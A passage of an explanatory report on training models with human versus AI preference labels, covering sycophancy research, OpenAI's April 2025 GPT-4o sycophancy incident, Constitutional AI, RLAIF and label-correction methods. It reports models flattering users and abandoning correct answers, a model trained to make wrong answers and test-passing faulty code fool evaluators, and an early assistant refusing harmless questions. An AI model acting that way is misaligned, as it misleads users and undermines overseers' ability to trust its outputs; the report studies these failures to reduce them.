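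If the anchoring argument is right, the model trained on AI labels should peak earlier, and its faults should be similar across prompts. The AI judge's scores should also keep rising after the panel's ratings start to fall. If pretraining already supplies what is needed, the two models should do about equally well throughout.

Further versions of the experiment could mix 500, 5,000 or 50,000 human labels into the AI data. If 500 closed the gap, human labels would be necessary but cheap. Repeating it with stronger base models would show whether the gap shrinks as models improve. Lambert says no study has focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks.

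The researchers would also need to check the panel. If its members share a weakness with the labellers, such as a preference for confident answers, they will favour the model trained on human labels even where it is wrong. The test set would therefore need questions whose answers the researchers can verify independently, alongside the questions of taste.

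## What goes wrong when models are trained on human approval?

Suppose the person with the ferritin result adds, "I assume it's just my periods." One reply agrees and reassures her. Another says that periods are a common cause, but that slow bleeding in the gut can cause the same result, so a doctor should look into it. She may well prefer the first reply, and a labeller comparing them may too. But if she has a bleed, she will later wish she had got the second.

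A label records what someone approved of when they read a response, which can differ from what is true and from what benefits the user. Even a reward model that predicted every label perfectly would therefore pass on the labellers' weaknesses. Over-optimisation is a separate problem, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model's predictions of those labels.

### A taste for agreement

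The most studied of these weaknesses is our preference for answers that agree with us. A model is called sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked. When users answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

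To see whether labellers had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a regression to predict the labeller's choice from those features. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Labellers rewarded truthfulness, but they also rewarded agreement with the user, which was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

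No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify a preference that small. Suppose agreement raises the chance from 50% to 56%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward gap of 0.24. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training then multiplies the likelihood of an agreeing reply, relative to an equally good one that doesn't agree, by 11.

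In another experiment, they studied persuasion instead of flattery. Crowdworkers, who could not use the internet, compared a reply that endorsed a common misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. These crowdworkers didn't necessarily hold the misconception themselves, so they had less reason to feel flattered, but they still found some of the false replies convincing. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

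### When training makes it worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition under which training increases sycophancy. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the starting model's replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. In this report's notation, their result amounts to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting replies)

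If the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and agreeing replies all score 0.24 higher, the trained model agrees 24% of the time at β = 1 and 73% at β = 0.1. If the starting model never agrees, training has no agreement to amplify.

Because the exponential gives so much weight to high scores, a few high-scoring replies can determine whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 1.5. Corrections score far better on average, and at β = 1 training cuts agreement from 20% to 10%. Heavier training, at β = 0.1, raises it to 65%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training on these labels reduces sycophancy.

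Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several replies from a model and kept the best-scoring one, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

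That split helps explain a mixed result in the 2023 study. Choosing the best of several replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. People prefer the truthful reply on most prompts but not all, so training harder on their comparisons can make a model more honest in one area and more sycophantic in another.

Sycophancy can also arise before a model is trained on human labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The base models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from someone unreliable. They presumably learned this from text in which professors are usually right.

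Training on comparisons can't be the only reason models give way when users object. In tests of small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions, base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every post-trained version dropped its answer more often than its base did, including some versions that had been trained only to imitate demonstrations. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

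### What users like, and what it does to them

Most of this research concerns factual claims, where a model's agreement with the user can be checked against the facts. People also ask models to judge their personal conduct, such as whether they were right to shout at a sister, and a model can flatter them in its answer without stating anything false.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 widely used models with people giving advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, they took the writer's side 51% of the time. (A Reddit vote is a loose sort of ground truth, but the researchers chose posts with a clear verdict.)

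Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Half talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to one that endorsed them less often. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

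Training a model on those ratings would have taught it to behave in the way that left people worse at settling their quarrels. More raters would not have helped, because the participants had rated the responses as they intended. Whether they noticed the flattery is a separate question. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise research on sycophancy for generally not examining how people perceive it, although the concept makes little sense without people.

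Newer models may be better. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where a reply is hard to check. Anthropic says the research shaped the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. These rates aren't comparable with the Reddit figure, because they cover ordinary conversations, while the Reddit cases were selected because the user was at fault. The classifier's criteria were also broader than whether Claude endorsed what the user had done, and included whether it pushed back and kept its praise in proportion.

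### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user approval helped to make ChatGPT worse when hundreds of millions of people were using it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

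The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

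Before release, the model did well in automatic evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold the model back because of the testers' impressions, and it released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well.

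By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people used the model. A model that learns to please users will do better on a test of whether users are pleased. The testers had a different standard, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. Their feedback was the only warning before launch of a failure that user feedback had helped cause.

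Users whose clicks serve as labels also wrote the prompt, often about their own lives, and have never seen a labelling guideline. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since that person is likely to share any misconception in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but it is a good reason to keep users' clicks separate from hired labellers' judgements.

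In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Within days, it published a fuller account that added a test for sycophancy before release, an opt-in trial phase, and a commitment to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that using this data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

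### Wrong answers that look right

Flattery is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. A model that had learned to make its mistakes look correct would be harder to catch, because it would have learned to fool the people checking it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can produce this. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One was built from human judgements of such arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated human checkers, who had written an average of 2.4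 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged the answers from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program. (The people whose judgements of arguments were used in training had no time limit.) Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after training |
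|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward model, the readers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves mid-argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators wrote.

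The experiment has serious flaws, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models saw only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the passage. On those questions, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so training could only make them sound more plausible.

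Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they restored the short passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. One of the original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, though the paper doesn't mention this.

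The critique seems right to me about ordinary training, where developers take care that the model can reach a correct answer, so the figures in the table shouldn't be read as typical.

 

The flawed set-up still resembles a situation developers face. A labeller who can't follow a proof or has no time to read a contract is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage.

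### Long answers and borrowed labels

Labellers who can't check an answer judge it by how it looks. In 2023, Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow programming questions and found errors in 52% of them and padding in 77%. Participants in their user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, largely because ChatGPT's were thorough and well written. They overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) found that an assertive tone skewed people's judgement of how many factual errors a text contained.

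Length is the easiest of these cues for a policy to exploit. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) showed that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement gained from reward models trained on preferences. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators responded by adding a ranking that adjusts statistically for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The adjustment is blunt, because some questions need a long answer. For example, a reply about low ferritin that lists five possible causes is both longer and better than one that names only heavy periods.

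Some labellers use a model to do their judging for them. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the rate was about 30%, and fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made copying and pasting difficult. Both estimates are old and come from writing tasks. Labellers may be less likely to use a model when comparing responses, since clicking is quicker than consulting a chatbot, but this would be harder to detect because a click leaves no text to examine.

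When labellers copy an AI judge, the errors they share with it matter more than the wasted money. In the earlier example, labellers are right 70% of the time and the judge always errs on the same tenth of cases. If a third of the labellers copy the judge, only 47% of the labels on those cases are right, so collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This happens once more than 29% of labellers copy the judge, which is below the range that Veselovsky and colleagues first measured.

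### Helping people judge

Most researchers who worry about these weaknesses propose giving labellers better tools, including help from AI, rather than dropping human feedback.

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), is a model that writes critiques of code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each bug. The model then critiqued the altered programs, and contractors compared the critiques. These contractors knew about the inserted bug, so a critique couldn't win simply by sounding clever.

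Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Pairing it with a person reduced these false alarms but left the number of real bugs caught about the same.

Debate gives the labeller two opposed models instead of one critic. Each argues for a different answer and attacks the other's case, and the labeller picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of passages as Wen and colleagues. The judges couldn't read the passage, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. With debate, human judges were 88% accurate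 and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without it. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, such as by sampling several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. Wen and colleagues reported the opposite effect for a model arguing unopposed.

Some of that gain comes from hearing about the passage at all. A fairer comparison is with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is right half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with human debaters and advisers, and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting a single adviser. Every question had an answer in a text that the debaters and advisers could quote. It is much less clear whether debate works as well when the evidence is a long chain of reasoning or clinical experience.

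It is also easier for people working with AI to beat unaided people than to beat the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI tended to improve their results, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

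In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check the factual claims in AI answers. Using the AI's rating where it was confident and a human's where it wasn't gave better results than using either alone. An AI assistant also made the human raters more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

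### When the model knows more than the labeller

Combinations of human and AI judgement fail as models get better because there are fewer errors left for the person to correct. Suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time, and a person reviewing its verdicts catches half of the wrong ones. The review improves accuracy only if the person overturns fewer than 5.6% of the correct verdicts. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%, or one correct verdict in 200. Few labellers overturn so few, particularly if they feel they are being paid to find errors.

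So the labeller's job has to get narrower. A labeller who can't say which of two replies about ferritin is medically better can still check, in ten seconds and with no training, a critique pointing out that one of them blames heavy periods the patient never mentioned. If the critique says that taking iron every other day works as well as taking it daily, the labeller can check whether the cited trial exists and reports that. Developers can measure how well this works by planting errors, as OpenAI did, and counting how many labellers find with and without critiques.

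If people review only the cases where the AI judge is unsure, they will never see the errors it makes confidently every time, which are the ones that training magnifies most. Some of the human checking therefore has to go to a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts, even though most will be right and dull to review.

The labeller remains the authority on questions of tone or advice, even if the model knows far more medicine, but it matters when the labeller is asked. The woman with low ferritin can say today which reply she likes. If the developer asked her again in three months, after the endoscopy, she might give a different and more useful answer, but the next model would have been trained long before then.

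## Can AI comparisons replace human comparisons?

If labellers favour agreeable and confident answers, an AI judge with written principles might do better, as well as costing less. In 2022, Anthropic faced a related problem: its crowdworkers had rewarded an early assistant for dodging awkward questions, and it often gave replies like "I can't answer that", sometimes for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by removing people from one part of the labelling, the choice of the less harmful answer.

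### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts from a model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness alone, which will therefore help with almost anything. In the first phase, this model corrects its own answers:

1. The researchers give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. They tell the model to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
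3. They ask for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the idea.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. They train a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with the largest models, skipping them made almost no difference to how harmless the revised answers were.

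In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate AI judge compares them. The judge receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 principles for comparing them, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" as its next token, so it can be 70–30 instead of a plain win. The labels train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as usual.

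These graded labels worked much better than plain wins and losses. But when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost always nearly certain, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this capped the target score gap between two answers at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, however confident the judge was. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

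| Material | From people | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Principles | All | None |

People therefore still supplied 43% of the comparisons. They also wrote the worked examples that showed the models how to criticise and compare, and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the results.

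In those tests, crowdworkers found the new model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it hardly ever dodged a question. But the human labels were at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had collected them by asking workers only for the more harmless answer, and a refusal is harmless. By the time of the final tests, it was telling workers to choose the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI judge beats people who have the same instructions, but it does show why a developer might want one. The judge can relabel everything after a principle changes, whereas changing the guidelines for people means buying the labels again.

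Too much training on the AI labels led the model to add boilerplate to its replies to hostile prompts, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, so people were still checking the model's output.

Anthropic's original constitution was a list of separate instructions. The version for Claude published in January 2026 is a long essay that explains why Anthropic wants each kind of behaviour and sets priorities for when aims conflict, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. The judge in 2022 had one short principle to apply to each pair, but a judge using the whole essay has to work out which passages matter and how to weigh them, so its rankings depend more on what it learned earlier.

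### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed too many things at once to show how AI labels compare with human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback versus reinforcement learning from human feedback). They took public datasets of answer pairs that people had already labelled, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label the pairs again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. A new group of people judged the results.

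| Verdict of human raters | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a Reddit post preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply to a risky prompt rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

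When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. That model was clearly better on harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%. This may be because the human labels were noisy, as they came from the early crowdworkers with whom Anthropic's researchers had often disagreed.

The two policies were equally popular even though the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices more accurately than the one trained on AI labels. It was right 79% of the time on summaries, compared with 74%, and 76% of the time on helpful dialogue, compared with 68%. Part of this lead may have come from learning the habits of one group of labellers, which would help the model predict that group's other choices without improving the policy's summaries. Lee and colleagues conclude that a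 reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, and that developers need people to judge the policy trained with it.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" reports that PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73 to 77% rate at which people agree with one another. This comparison favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the labeller had expressed high confidence. The model's choices also depended on the order of the summaries, a bias people are less likely to share. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, it chose the same position again 18% of the time, usually the first. To address this, they asked the model twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

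An AI judge can score every new answer during reinforcement learning, which people can't do. Lee and colleagues tried this with PaLM 2 XS, using its scores out of ten in place of a reward model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that the judge's scores don't depend on a set of old answers, whereas a reward model is trained on such a set and becomes less accurate as new answers diverge from it.

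These tasks are all short, though, and almost anyone can judge them. Checking a summary against a Reddit post takes a minute and no training. The experiments didn't include a contract, a long program or a diagnosis. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. They also didn't test the two kinds of label under much heavier optimisation, where the anchoring argument predicts that a judge's consistent errors would do the most damage.

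### How much of the gain comes from a stronger model?

For a while, developers of open models commonly had GPT-3.5 write the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 judge the comparisons. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 in both roles.

In one study, researchers trained several open base models on the same set of prompts. Adding GPT-4's comparisons to GPT-3.5's demonstrations usually raised a model's win rate against a fixed opponent by more than ten percentage points. But training on GPT-4's demonstrations alone did at least as well for every base model, and adding GPT-4's comparisons after that helped little or not at all. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4. The set-up favoured the comparisons, because the model that made them also graded the final answers, using the same instructions.

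A small simulation suggests why a student model can gain more from imitating a strong model than from comparisons between its own answers. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, and the strong model's answers rank around the 80th percentile while the student's rank around the 40th. Comparisons between the student's own answers can only push it towards the best of what it already writes, while imitation takes it straight to the 80th percentile.

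So some of the early successes of AI feedback came from using a better teacher model, whose demonstrations could have produced the same gains more simply. Sharma, Keh and colleagues warn against extending this conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare long, careful answers than to write them, so human comparisons can guide a model toward better answers than human demonstrations contain. For an AI, comparing answers can cost more than writing one, because it has to read two answers before giving a verdict.

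The criticism also matters less at the frontier, where a developer may have no stronger model to imitate. Lee and colleagues got a clear improvement even with a small judge, PaLM 2 XS, which agreed with human labels on only 63% of pairs. When it labelled the summaries, the trained model beat its starting point 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge.

### Dividing the work

A developer can use both human and AI labels, but simply pooling them may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds together, the resulting summaries were no better than with human labels alone. Lambert says that in later work, on a wider range of tests, the best balance came from sending a set of difficult items to people and most of the rest to an AI judge.

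*Hybrid Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Miranda and colleagues, describes a router that decides which items people should label and which an AI should label. They collected human and AI labels for the same items, then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. The router picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Its mixtures produced better reward models than either all-human or all-AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns, so sending people only the hardest items would have wasted some of their time.

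In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI first labels every item. A reward model trains on those labels, and its scores help identify the ones most likely to be wrong. People correct these, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports that this matches the quality of fully human labelling while avoiding most of the human work.

A reward model is better at finding a judge's isolated mistakes than its consistent biases. If a judge mislabels one reply about ferritin but gets similar replies right, the reward model learns the general pattern, and the wrong label stands out. But if the judge consistently prefers replies that open with reassurance, the reward model learns that preference, and the labels that look wrong may be the few where the judge chose correctly.

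Companies also split labelling between models and people outside preference training. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data according to written rules. The system estimates whether a model can label an item reliably straight away, or could do so with longer reasoning. If neither is likely, a person decides. The company can set a budget for human review at launch and adjust it as results come in. The paper treats the reviewer's decision as ground truth, but says reviewers can be inconsistent on subjective rules.

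People and AI can also work on the same item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares ways of relabelling pairs that people had already verified. People working without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on the rest. AI labelling guided by people matched 87% and 77%, and these figures rose to 93% and 84% when the AI also saw similar items that people had labelled. The verified labels came from the same project, so the test may favour the project's own methods. Even so, the gains over people working without AI tools were larger on objective tasks, where there was a fact to look up.

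### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs of replies, each with one long and one short reply. An AI judge labels them all and picks the longer reply 70% of the time. People label 10,000 of the pairs and pick the longer reply only 60% of the time. If the developer uses the human labels for those 10,000 pairs and the judge's for the rest, the longer reply wins in 69% of the combined labels, so the human labels barely reduce the preference for length.

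The human labels do much more good as a measurement of the judge's error. On the 10,000 shared pairs the judge overrates length by ten points, so the developer can subtract ten points everywhere and get 60%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to direct preference optimisation:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the small set)

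The part in brackets estimates how far the judge's errors distort the training loss. Because the human labels may come from an older dataset, with answers by a different model, the method gives more weight to pairs the current model would be likely to write. Xia and colleagues tested it on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, where it beat simple mixing and performed nearly as well as training entirely on human labels.

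The small human set limits how precise the correction can be. In the example, if the judge and the people agree on 75% of the shared pairs, the 90,000 pairs that only the judge labelled make the estimate about as precise as 12,500 human labels would, up from 10,000, even with the best weighting. At 90% agreement, the estimate is about as precise as it would be with 24,000 human labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of limit applies to training. Unless the AI and human signals are perfectly correlated, a method that removes all the bias leaves some noise that depends on the number of human labels and that extra AI labels can't reduce.

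They therefore accept some bias in return for less noise. Their formula for the share of the correction to apply, when AI labels are plentiful, is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S measures how much noise one human label leaves in the correction. In the example with 75% agreement, B is 0.1 and S is about 0.19. With 10,000 human labels, a is above 0.99, so the developer should apply almost all of the correction. With 20 it is about a half, because the estimate of the bias is then as likely to mislead as to help. During training, n counts the human labels in a single update, which may be few even when the whole dataset is large. The method estimates the quantities as training goes along, since nobody knows B in advance.

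Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier correction methods when human labels are scarce. Their largest experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences came from AI, so the trusted labels in those experiments were presumably a stand-in for human ones.

Both methods also treat the human label as the truth, so they improve an AI judge only where the labellers' judgment is better than its own. If the AI judge prefers the flattering reply 50% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time, the correction will increase the preference for flattery.

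### What 100,000 comparisons cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4, a ratio of about 11 to 1. By 2026, Lambert put the price of a human comparison at $1 or more, and it can exceed $10 per prompt. An AI comparison now costs less than a cent, which makes the ratio at least 100 to 1.

| Plan for 100,000 comparisons | At $1 per human label | At $10 per human label |
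|---|---|---|
| People label everything | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI labels everything, people also label 10% | $11,000 | $101,000 |
| AI labels everything | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Sending 10% of comparisons to people cuts the cost by about 90% compared with all-human labelling, but people still account for more than 90% of what remains. Choosing those comparisons well therefore matters far more than making the AI judge cheaper, particularly since the ones that most need a person tend to be expensive to label. A physicist on $170 an hour who spends five minutes on a pair costs about $14, so 10,000 such labels would cost $142,000, more than having generalists label all 100,000 pairs at $1 each.

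These sums determine what a university group can do. But even the million-dollar plan costs only twice as much as the typical smaller contract that Lambert describes, so price alone is a weak reason for a frontier developer to give up human comparisons. Lambert recommends that newcomers begin with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add people later. He reports that frontier labs still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that AI preferences perform about as well. The labs may see a benefit in their products that the studies don't measure, or they may be overpaying. Lambert notes that no one has studied whether human data gives a developer finer control over a model's behaviour in a real product.

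Open developers differ in how much they rely on human comparisons. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used GPT-4o to judge the comparisons for Tülu 3. For the reasoning version of its later model Olmo 3, it paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a much smaller one and counted the large model's answers as better, without using a judge. Nvidia's Nemotron models use a mixture of AI feedback and human comparisons from Scale AI, building on the HelpSteer datasets. The Ai2 models show that a developer can build a capable assistant without buying new human comparisons. However, they were not competing with the frontier models of their day, and Nvidia, which can afford human labellers, chose to keep using them.

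### Inherited labels

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, the AI judge for Tülu 3, on human feedback, so Tülu 3 benefited from comparisons that OpenAI had paid for. If most AI judges were also trained on human feedback, AI feedback may be passing on human labels instead of replacing them. How much a judge's ratings reflect human labels depends on how its developer trained it.

| Judge | What people had contributed, besides the text for pretraining |
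|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, choosing directly | Principles and a few worked examples |
| PaLM 2 in Lee and colleagues' study | Task instructions, and any human-written examples in its training to follow instructions |
| Constitutional AI, reasoning step by step | Principles, worked examples and comparisons for helpfulness |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Demonstrations and comparisons |

The first two judges produced useful labels without any reinforcement learning on human preferences. A judge therefore doesn't need to be trained on human comparisons, at least for spotting harmful replies and ranking short texts. Someone still has to tell it what to look for. Dung and Mai include the human-written constitution in their definition of reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

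The experiments support using AI comparisons instead of buying new human ones to train a developer's next model for summaries, short dialogue and harmlessness. They don't test whether AI comparisons can end a model's dependence on human judgement, because every AI judge had learned from human writing and worked from human instructions. In the studies by Lee and Bai, people also decided which model was better.

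An AI judge trained on human comparisons can save money, because a developer pays for the comparisons once and the judge can then label millions of pairs. But the judge also inherits the labellers' mistakes. If Anthropic had trained its AI judge on its older harmlessness labels, the judge would probably have favoured evasive answers, and would have kept doing so after the company changed its mind about them. A judge trained on human approval may also have learned the preference for agreement that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in Anthropic's comparisons. Using that judge to check for sycophancy is therefore less reliable than it seems, and new human labels would help only if the labellers didn't share that preference.

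Inherited labels also record what people were asked to judge at the time. InstructGPT's labellers compared single answers to short prompts. An AI agent may now work for hours and finish a job by getting around a restriction its user forgot to mention. An AI judge can extrapolate from older labels to decide whether the agent did well, but the people who made those labels were never asked to judge such a case.

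## Can a model be trained without any human labels?

The AI judges discussed so far all worked from human instructions, and some had also learned from human comparisons. In a stricter experiment in 2025, a group led by Jiaxin Wen took base models, which have had no post-training, and had each one label its own training data.

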